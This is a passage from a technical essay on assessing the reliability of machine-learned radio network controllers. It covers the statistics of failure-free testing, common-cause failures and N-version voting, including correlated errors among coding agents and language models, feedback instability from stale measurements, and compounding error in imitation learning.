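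Voting also cut failures due to misclassification by up to 35 per cent compared with a single model. These comparisons are useful and hold whatever the value of λ_AI, but some make the framework look better than it is. The 15-minute figure is based on the assumption that people have to read through logs, so much of the difference comes from automation rather than better detection. Packet loss also remains well above the 1 per cent limit that the paper cites for critical services.

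The absolute reliability figures are much weaker. The framework's reliability stays above 0.9999 for nearly the whole run according to the reliability graph's caption, but above 0.9 for up to 4,000 seconds according to the text. Under an exponential model, a reliability of 0.9 at 4,000 seconds corresponds to an MTBF of about ten and a half hours, while staying above 0.9999 for all 5,000 seconds would require an MTBF of about 19 months. The baseline's 0.85 at 4,000 seconds corresponds to just under seven hours.

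The authors also equate 0.9999 with one failure per 10,000 seconds. At that rate the reliability at 4,000 seconds is

exp(−4,000/10,000) = exp(−0.4) = 0.67

and it drops to 0.9999 after a single second. The figure would work as an availability if every failure lasted one second. With the eight-minute recovery in the table, availability would be about 95 per cent.

### How much testing a claim needs

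Suppose that an operator wants to show that a controller fails no more than once per 100,000 hours, and tests it for T hours without seeing a failure. If the true rate were λ, the chance of such a clean run would be exp(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, T is 300,000 hours, or 34 years. A single failure during the test raises the required time to about 4.7/λ, or 54 years.

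| Claim | Failure-free operation for 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| One failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours (4 months) |
| One failure per 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| One failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| One failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

The same rule applies to simulated time. The twenty runs by Lizos and colleagues, at 5,000 seconds each, total 100,000 seconds, which would support an MTBF of only about nine hours even if none had contained a failure. Supporting the caption's figure would take about 30,000 failure-free runs.

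Butler and Finelli wrote about flight controls and similar systems, for which a typical requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. That implies an MTBF of ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure per ten million hours. They call the range that includes one failure per 100,000 hours "moderate", so their argument does not rule out the operator's claim.

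They also considered whether developers could test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

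Their main argument is Bayesian: it starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. A good record supports a forecast about as long as itself.

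Telecommunications has two advantages over aviation here. The first is that an operator can run the same xApp in 1,000 cells at once and collect 300,000 hours in under a fortnight. However, those hours count only for cells with a similar profile, and a fortnight of data from March doesn't cover conditions during harvest.

The other is that some controllers decide slowly, so engineers can test them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day could meet even the flight requirement in 1.3 years of testing. With ten inputs a second, it would take 1.1 million years. To show that the xApp gives no more than one wrong command in 500 nights, an operator needs 1,500 nights without a wrong command. Those nights would take four years in a live cell, or two and a half minutes if each were tested in a tenth of a second.

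The 1,500 nights must still have the right mix of conditions, and somebody must decide which command was correct on each. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on whether the simulator and the method of judging its results are trustworthy. They also say that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence, and that their earlier paper is often misread as setting a universal limit of one in 10,000 or 100,000.

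### What prior evidence can save

Most assessors begin with some knowledge. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, this prior belief can count as extra failure-free hours. If the target is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the test lasts 1,000, the prior must supply nearly all of the million. They add that such a belief needs a scientific basis, which a developer's good record rarely provides. Even if a method has succeeded in all ten of its past projects, an observer who started with no opinion should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the next project fails.

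Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Full Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains, is hard to get from an assessor. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced, takes only the beliefs that the evidence justifies and fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as possible. Researchers have applied it to autonomous vehicles.

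Suppose that engineers are 90 per cent sure, before the test, that a controller fails no more than once per million hours, and have no further opinion. The operator still wants to claim no more than one failure per 100,000 hours. The most pessimistic reading puts the 90 per cent at exactly one failure per million hours and the other 10 per cent just above the operator's limit. After T failure-free hours, the confidence in the claim is

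0.9 × exp(−T/1,000,000) / [0.9 × exp(−T/1,000,000) + 0.1 × exp(−T/100,000)]

which reaches 95 per cent at about 83,000 hours. The prior evidence has cut the test from 34 years to nine and a half. With a prior confidence of only 50 per cent, the test would take 37 years, so a weak prior saves nothing. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the pessimistic answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

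The calculation above also assumes that each hour of testing is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that, with weak prior evidence, more failure-free runs can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Roughly, a slightly inadequate system would also produce a long clean record if it kept meeting the same easy case. This is a serious concern for the xApp because 300 quiet winter nights are so alike that they amount to far fewer than 300 tests.

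A learned controller also has fewer sources of prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that good development practice and formal proof can support a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults at all. That is plausible for a short shutdown program with a complete specification, but nobody has such a specification for the xApp, and its developers expect it to be wrong some of the time. Results from similar cells and from earlier versions are better candidates for prior evidence, provided that the operator can show how similar they are.

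### Missing hours in the nuclear records

Nuclear plants have used digital controls for decades, so their records are a possible source of real failure rates. Idaho National Laboratory searched an industry database for these rates and found 636 events between 1997 and 2023 that potentially involved digital control. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) classifies 31 events as both hardware and software.

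| | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 489 | 178 |
| Cause unknown | 433 (88.5 per cent) | 109 (61.2 per cent) |

Ageing was the most common known cause of hardware events, with 33. Of the software events, 16 were attributed to programming errors and 12 to wrong settings, while another 20 were labelled only "software issues". Reports to the regulator describe events in more detail, but the laboratory found only 43 relevant ones from 2016 to 2023.

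Missing causes make it hard to know what to fix, but missing operating hours are a bigger problem for anyone who needs a failure rate. The aviation estimate was possible because the total operating hours, 336 million, were known. The nuclear database records running hours and demands for pumps, valves and generators, but not for software, and it does not consistently identify the digital devices. Liu and colleagues conclude that the data help to identify what fails and how, but cannot yet support routine estimates of failure rates. The number of events fell from 57 in 2001 to two in 2023, but without knowing how many devices were running, nobody can tell how much of that fall reflects better equipment.

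The NRC review considers estimating the failure rate from the operating hours of the hardware connected to the failed software. This would leave out the hours of every component that never failed, so it would tend to overestimate the rate. The review favors having plants report hours and demands for each digital device.

A network operator could do this more easily, since an xApp can log every decision with the software version and the cell. The log would also need to include the conditions under which the xApp made each decision, because a million hours of operation in city centres would provide very little evidence about the campsite.

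## Redundancy when controllers make the same mistakes

If an xApp gives a wrong command on one night in 500, an operator might install a second one. Suppose that the base station in North now switches off a carrier only when both xApps order it. In a block diagram they are two boxes in parallel, so their failure probabilities multiply:

1/500 × 1/500 = 1/250,000

If the two xApps failed independently, both would give a wrong command on the same night about once in 685 years. But if the second xApp is a copy of the first, with the same weights, both give the same wrong command one night in 500. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that copying an ordinary program also copies its design faults.

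Copies can still help when their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose paired machines ran the same software slightly out of step. The pairs survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many of the failures depended on a momentary state that did not arise on both machines. Two copies of the xApp that read their measurements a minute apart might produce different outputs on a night when the measurements are borderline. But the harvest crew works at the edge of the cell for hours, so both copies would read much the same pattern.

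### The beta factor

The beta-factor model quantifies common-cause failures, such as when a flood or a bad software update stops both servers in a redundant pair. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failure rate comes from failures that affect all the redundant components at once, and the rest from failures that affect only that component.

In the first worked example, two servers each failed at a rate of 0.0001 per hour and took eight hours to repair. If β is 10 per cent, shared failures occur at a rate of 0.00001 per hour, or about once in 11 years. If both servers come back together after the usual eight hours, the resulting unavailability is

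0.00001 × 8 = 0.00008

or about 42 minutes a year. Separate failures that happen to overlap add only 16 seconds.

| Share of failures that hit both servers | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds |
| 1 per cent | 4.5 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 42 minutes |
| All | 7 hours |

The pair needs a β of about 1 per cent or less to reach five nines. A third server would not help much if the shared failures hit it too, because it would remove most of the 16 seconds of downtime from independent failures but none of the 42 minutes from shared ones.

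*An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2021) applies the model to a digital system with four redundant divisions that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For one type of processor, the paper estimates the probability of an individual failure at 1.6 in 10,000 and the probability of a shared software failure in all four divisions at 8.5 in a million. Four independent failures at the individual rate would have a probability of about 6 in 10 million billion.

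Even so, shared software failures contributed little to the whole system's failure probability of 1.3 in a million. The main contributor was a mechanical common-cause failure of the control rods. Zhang and colleagues credit the highly redundant design and the reliability of its digital parts. Redundancy is therefore still useful despite common-cause failure, but the calculation needs a value for β, which they estimated from existing data.

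An operator cannot look up a single β for the xApps. The value might be a few per cent for server breakdowns, but it is 100 per cent for wrong commands from two copies of the same controller, and somewhere in between for two differently trained controllers. The nuclear industry has had a similar problem. Korsah and Wood (2015), in *Identification of Modeling Approaches To Support Common-Cause Failure Analysis*, found no readily available models for judging how well a design protects against common-cause failures, so engineers had to rely on subjective assessment and best practice.

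### Why separately built programs still fail together

The usual defence against copied faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a vote on the programs' outputs. Its early supporters hoped that programs written by teams who never spoke to each other would fail independently.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically why redundant programs are unlikely to fail independently. Its model covers all the programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty of the input. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

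Now choose two programs separately. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither team influenced the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the result you would calculate from a block diagram. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked in complete isolation.

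Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest never cause a failure. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and independence predicts a joint failure on one in a million. The true figure is

0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. If one program has just failed, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the other program's chance of failing on it is one in ten rather than one in 1,000.

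The same calculation works for North, where on 2 per cent of nights the only phones in use are at the edge. Suppose that one in ten separately trained xApps would give the wrong command on such a night. Two of them would both be wrong on about one night in 5,000, which is a tenth of the failure rate for a single xApp but 50 times the block diagram's figure of one in 250,000.

Larger groups of voters have the same problem. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and the operator wants a majority vote to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but in this case it takes 17. Adding voters can also make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on a particular input, a majority of three is wrong on it 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 68 per cent. Voting is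 sure to help on average if no input causes more than half of the programs to fail.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

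Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors of geometry. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

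Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study for years. They blamed a "casual programming process" and inadequate testing, and said a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment, in which six teams produced very few identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed independently. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA experiment in which 20 programs from four universities did not fail independently either. Its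 method was close to the one UCLA recommended, and one of the critics took part in it.

Knight and Leveson were clearly right on the narrow question of independence. Their data also show that voting helped, and they never claimed otherwise. On average, a single program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. Their failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on only about one if the programs had failed independently.

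### AI models that make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
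| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students but gained much less from voting. Many of their programs made the same mistake, again in geometry, of computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Pairing programs from different agent systems often didn't help. Of the 158 such pairs in which both programs had failures to compare, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

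Ron and colleagues seem to overstate their results somewhat when they call them the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. One program accounts for more than half of the failures, and the other 47 average about 173 failures each, so much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program. About two-thirds of the three-program groups never failed, which is a real benefit, but the rest failed on 416 tests on average.

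The models in this experiment wrote ordinary programs, but models that answer questions themselves also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate is substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It is also higher for more accurate models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build an ensemble from the best models available.

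When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

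*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. This comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because forecasters who are all unsure make correlated errors whatever their reasoning. For example, if three forecasters answered "50 per cent" to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

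Some agreement on wrong answers also comes from the questions, since even unrelated models may give the same plausible wrong answer. To allow for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question in a set of hard science problems five times, then compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with a baseline estimated from all the other models. Agreement above the baseline suggests that the two models have something in common.

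These are all language models, and network controllers may resemble each other more or less than language models do. We still have good reason to expect some shared errors. Two vendors may train their xApps in the same simulator or on traffic from the same few networks, and once installed, both xApps read the same measurements.

### The case for diversity

An operator can also try to make the controllers differ. Littlewood and Miller extended the Eckhardt–Lee model in this direction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose that one team must use method A and another method B, so that each method has its own difficulty function. The chance that both programs fail is then

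E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if a program built with method A can fail on only 1 per cent of inputs, and one built with method B on only a different 1 per cent, the two never fail together.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anybody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but forced diversity can be worthwhile without one. If methods A and B produce equally reliable programs that tend to fail on somewhat different inputs, a pair with one program from each will on average fail together less often than a pair built by one method. If B is much less reliable than A, two programs built with A may be the better choice.

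The benefit is also less certain for majority votes. Suppose that harvests, road diversions and campsite nights each make up five nights in 1,000, with no overlap. Controller A is wrong on harvests and diversions, B on diversions and campsite nights, and C on campsite nights and harvests. Each controller is wrong on ten nights in 1,000, but the majority vote is wrong on 15, because two of the three controllers are wrong on each of those nights. Three copies of any one controller would be wrong on only ten.

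Industry has never settled whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320 family, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the development teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

### What a voting ensemble would have to show

An operator who wants to count a voting ensemble of controllers, such as the one Lizos and colleagues propose, as redundancy should measure how often the whole ensemble is wrong. Multiplying the members' failure rates is not enough, because it assumes that they fail independently. For life-critical systems, measuring the ensemble's failure rate is infeasible, and Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot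 justify assuming independence there either. Most network controllers have much easier targets. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a pair of xApps gives no more than one wrong command in 5,000 nights requires 15,000 simulated nights without a wrong command, which takes 25 minutes at ten simulated nights a second.

If the xApps were trained in the same simulator now used to test them, and that simulator contains no harvest crews, they may all share a weakness that the test will not reveal. Some of the test nights should therefore come from records of live networks that no developer used for training.

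The operator should also break the results down by type of night, because an average can hide conditions in which most members are wrong and extra voters make the vote worse. The operator should compare the vote with the best single member, since the Colombian vote would have looked respectable beside an average model.

The rule for handling disagreements also matters. Leaving a carrier on only uses some extra electricity, so the base station can do that whenever the controllers disagree, which makes mistakes they don't share fairly harmless. But an on-or-off decision can be wrong in only one way, so any two controllers that are both wrong will agree. With a numerical setting such as a handover threshold, two wrong controllers may give different values, but so may two sound ones, so the voter needs a rule for how close values must be to count as agreement.

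Finally, the members need different sources of information. If idle phones send no signal reports one night, every controller that relies on those reports is likely to be wrong, and adding a fourth or fifth such voter doesn't help. A simple rule that keeps the low-frequency carrier on during harvest weeks would probably help more.

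## Feedback between the controller and the network it controls

The calculations so far have treated each command separately from earlier ones. That is reasonable for the energy-saving xApp, because last night's choice of carrier has almost no effect on where people are tonight. It is less reasonable for the xApp that balances traffic between North and South, because the load it measures is partly the result of its own last command. A command that looks sensible by itself can therefore belong to a series that makes the network worse.

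A fault tree cannot represent such a series. If the xApp relieves South by overloading North and then moves the phones back, an analyst who traces the causes of "South is overloaded" arrives at "South is overloaded" again, so the calculation needs its own answer as an input. A block diagram cannot show an effect on an earlier box. Cutting the loop, as NASA's handbook advises, makes the calculation possible but removes the feedback that causes the failure.

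### A load balancer with no broken parts

Let x(k) be the imbalance between the two cells at step k, in percentage points of load. At each step the xApp moves enough traffic to remove 1.2 times the imbalance it has measured. With fresh data, this overcorrection does little harm:

x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2 x(k) = −0.2 x(k)

Each step leaves a fifth of the imbalance, on the opposite side, and it soon disappears. Now suppose that the measurements are one step old:

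x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2 x(k−1)

The table follows both versions after a sudden imbalance of 10 points in a network that was balanced until then.

| Step | Fresh data | Data one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −11.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −25.5 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

With old data, the xApp does nothing at first because its measurements still show a balanced network. It then removes 12 points, which nearly solves the problem. But the next measurement it receives was taken before that correction, so it removes another 12.

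To find the rate of growth, try a solution of the form x(k) = r^k. This gives

r² − r + 1.2 = 0

r = (1 ± √(1 − 4.8)) / 2 = 0.5 ± 0.975i

The roots are complex, so the imbalance oscillates. Their magnitude is √1.2, or about 1.095, so the oscillations grow by about 9.5 per cent a step and double in under eight steps.

If the xApp removes g times the measured imbalance at each step, the loop is stable for any g below 2 when the data are fresh. This limit falls to 1 when the data are one step old and to 0.62 when they are two steps old. A controller can therefore pass every test in a simulator with instant measurements and still be unstable in a network where measurements arrive slightly late.

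Real swings eventually stop growing because a cell's load cannot fall below zero or exceed its capacity. They die out within a few steps if the data become fresh again, whereas retries can sustain an overload after its trigger has gone. While the swings last, phones move back and forth for no benefit and overload each cell in turn.

Throughout this, the servers are running, the measurements were accurate when the base stations took them, and the base stations carry out every command, so every box in the block diagram is working. An analyst could add "measurements arrive one step late" to the fault tree, but the delay is harmless if g is 0.8. The tree would need an AND gate joining the delay to a g above 1, and nobody would know to draw that gate before solving the equation. After that, the tree can still help calculate how often equipment faults cause the delay.

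Zou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing and Explaining Stability across Heterogeneous Load Balancing using Calculus Network Dynamics*, derive a limit for larger networks with fresh data. In their simplest model, each base station closes a fraction ε of the gap between its load and each neighbour's at every step. The loads converge if

ε < 2/λmax

where λmax (no relation to the failure rate) is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records which stations are neighbours. For two stations it is 2, so ε must be below 1. For one station surrounded by six others it is 7, and ε must be below 0.29, so a setting that works for a pair of cells may be unstable in a dense city network.

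They also simulated 16 base stations with a simple balancing rule that was not learned. The loads drew closer together at first, but then some stations kept handing phones to each other without any improvement. Zou and colleagues attribute this to differences in the radio capacity a phone needs, rather than to stale data. A phone may need more capacity in its new cell than it freed in the old one, so the transfers do not cancel out. They recommend stopping handovers once the difference in load is small enough.

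### The shape of the delay

Late commands can be as harmful as late measurements. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (Abe and Phung-Duc, 2026) studies a dispatcher that sends jobs to the emptier of two servers. In one version the dispatcher has old information, and in the other it has current information but the jobs take time to arrive. Small imbalances between the servers follow the same equation in both versions.

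The equation also shows that the average delay isn't enough to predict stability. Suppose that the average delay is as long as the average job. The strength of the feedback is the arrival rate at each server multiplied by how sharply the dispatcher favours the emptier one, with the average job's duration as the unit of time. Abe and Phung-Duc's formulas then give these limits:

| Distribution of the delay | Small imbalances grow if the strength exceeds |
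|---|---|
| Exponential | No limit: they always die out |
| Two exponential stages in a row | 9 |
| Fixed | 2.3 |

The simplest way to put a delay into a continuous-time Markov chain is to add one state, "job on its way", with a constant rate of leaving it. This makes the delay exponential, the only distribution in the table that can never cause instability. An engineer could build a chain with the correct average delay and conclude that the dispatcher is safe at a strength of 15, when a fixed delay of the same length would make it unstable at 2.3. Splitting the delay into more stages fixes this but adds states.

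Data-centre networks have the same problem on a scale of microseconds. According to *PSP* (2026), sending traffic to the shortest queue works well with fresh data, but when the data is stale, too much traffic goes to a queue that was short a moment ago, and the load oscillates.

In radio networks, the acceptable delay depends on the task. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) gives a typical range of 10 milliseconds to one second for an xApp's control loop. Base stations schedule individual transmissions themselves because a round trip to an outside controller can take too long.

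Such a loop can run close to the limit. *Toward Native ISAC Support in O-RAN Architectures for 6G* (2026) measured a prototype in which a base station application sent reports to an xApp every 10 milliseconds. The median report took 3.9 milliseconds to arrive, but 6.6 per cent took at least 10, by which time the next one was due. Occasional late reports would not destabilise the load balancer above. If the second report after the 10-point surge came late, the imbalance would go from 10 to −2 to −14, but fresh data would then bring it to 2.8 and −0.6. A long run of late reports, for instance when the network is busiest, would be more serious.

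One remedy is to wait for each command to take effect before giving another. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) does this with AI agents that control a test network. The agents decide every five seconds, and the full loop takes an estimated seven, so the system holds each setting for eight. The test software will not start if the holding time is shorter than the estimated delay. The same rule would stabilise the load balancer even with a g of 1.2. If it acted only on every second step, its data would always reflect its last command. Waiting also slows the response to real changes in traffic.

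### Type I and Type II interactions

Nuclear engineers call these effects Type I and Type II interactions. The terms come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Current State of Reliability Modeling Methodologies for Digital Systems* (NUREG/CR-6901), which Aldemir, Miller and colleagues at Ohio State University wrote in 2006. A Type I interaction is between a control system and the process it controls, such as the heating or pressurisation of a reactor. A Type II interaction is between parts of the control system itself, for example when two tasks share a processor or exchange data over the same link.

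The swings between North and South are a Type I interaction, but a Type II interaction could start them. If the program that collects measurements shares a server with another xApp, a burst of work in that xApp may make the measurements arrive a step late. Neither program has failed, and the delay might be harmless in a system that only displays the measurements to an engineer. Aldemir and colleagues quote a general rule for control loops that the whole sequence of measuring, deciding and sending a command must be faster than the response of the process.

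A special gate lets a static fault tree account for the order of events, but in a control loop the exact time of a failure can matter too.

The report's main example is a boiling water reactor with a small leak, which Hassan and Aldemir analysed in 1990. A pump sprays water into the reactor vessel when the water level falls too low, and a relief valve opens when the pressure rises too high. The pressure and the level can each become too high or too low, which gives four top events. If the relief valve sticks shut, either the pressure reaches its upper limit first or the level reaches its lower limit first, depending on the water level at that moment. The same failures in the same order can therefore lead to different top events.

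An event tree branches forward from an initial accident, and fault trees often supply the probabilities at each branch. Hassan and Aldemir compared a conventional analysis using these trees with a dynamic method that followed pressure and level over time. In 1989, Aldemir did the same for controllers that keep the water in a tank between two levels. The fault in that study was "setpoint drift", a random shift in the level that a controller aims for.

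| System | Top event | Classical estimate compared with the dynamic one |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling | Low pressure | 3 times as high |
| Reactor cooling | Low water level | Twice as high |
| Reactor cooling | High pressure or high water level | Close |
| Tank with setpoint drift | Overflow | From about equal to 20 times as high |

Aldemir and colleagues report that the classical estimate was too high in every comparison they found. They attribute this partly to the assumption that a fault spreads through the system instantly. A fault actually takes time to push the water to its limit, and the pressure may reach its own limit first, so counting both outcomes in full gives too high a total.

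Overestimates are usually safer than underestimates, but they still cause problems. The same assumption can distort the calculation of which failures matter most, so an operator may spend money on the wrong component. An estimate 20 times too high could also rule out a good design.

The pattern is also limited evidence because it rests on a few comparisons of fairly simple systems. Aldemir and colleagues found no comparisons for an actual digital control system. They also warn that the classical method can miss dependencies between failures because it leaves out some of the ways a system fails. A tree gives zero probability to anything it leaves out. For the load balancer, a tree made up only of component faults would give no chance of swings while every component is sound, so it would underestimate the risk.

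The report concludes that classical methods may be good enough for a digital control system that lacks certain features, but the traffic balancer can easily have all of them.

| Feature that makes the classical method doubtful | In the traffic balancer |
|---|---|
| The process has several top events, loops, or a long delay between a fault and its effect | Either cell can become overloaded, and each command affects the next measurement |
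| The system has memory | The xApp may use earlier measurements as well as the latest |
| Tasks compete for computing resources | Other xApps may run on the same server |
| The system anticipates the future state of the process | A learned controller may predict the load before it acts |

The condition about memory makes more sense as a warning about outputs that depend on earlier events, because taken literally it would exclude every computer. These features matter little when calculating how often both of the xApp's servers are down at the same time.

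The distinction has lasted in the nuclear industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to study traditional methods, which it described as those that do not explicitly model a system's interactions with the plant's physical processes, or the timing of those interactions.

### Compounding error

A handwritten load-balancing rule can also be unstable, but machine learning adds another problem. A learned controller is reliable only in situations similar to its training data, and its own commands partly determine which situations it encounters.

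Suppose the xApp learned from the records of an older rule that never let either cell go above 85 per cent load, and one bad threshold then pushes South to 95 per cent. The records contain nothing like this, so the xApp's next command is little better than a guess and may push the network even further from the recorded conditions. The xApp's operational profile therefore depends on its own commands as well as on where the operator installs it.

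*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of error, which appears only when a trained network starts to control the process. It adds to any error the network made in learning from the original data.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let ε be the controller's chance of a mistake in the situations that the expert met, and T the number of steps. If its commands had no effect on later inputs, it would make εT mistakes on average. With feedback, the limit is

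εT²

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

The controller reaches this limit only in an extreme case. Suppose that, in situations the expert met, it has a one-in-ten chance of a mistake at the first step and none at the other 99, so the average over 100 steps is still 0.001. If it never recovers from a mistake at the first step, it gets all 100 steps wrong, and the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ross and colleagues cite a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous answer as input. With the same ε and T, that program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, still 47 times the number without feedback.

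Developers can often reduce this by training the controller on the situations it creates. Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The developers run the controller, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data, and retrain it. After several rounds, the data include South at 95 per cent and the right response to it.

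If the controller's chance of a mistake in its own situations is ε, the extra cost is then at most

uεT

where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can put things right within three steps, u is about 3 and the limit is 0.3 mistakes' worth of cost. If even the expert cannot recover, u may be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise finds that being able to consult the expert does not help in the worst case.

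How much a controller's mistakes compound therefore depends heavily on the network's ability to recover. The energy-saving xApp starts nearly fresh every night, so its mistakes hardly compound. The traffic balancer may act every second, but a good command can usually undo a bad one soon afterwards, so its u should be small unless an overload has longer-lasting effects.

The εT² limit applies most naturally to choices between separate options, such as which carrier to switch off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can be much worse for numerical settings, such as a handover threshold. Even if the process is stable and the expert is smooth and predictable, the error of a similarly smooth controller can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This result applies to any method that learns only from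 the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning.

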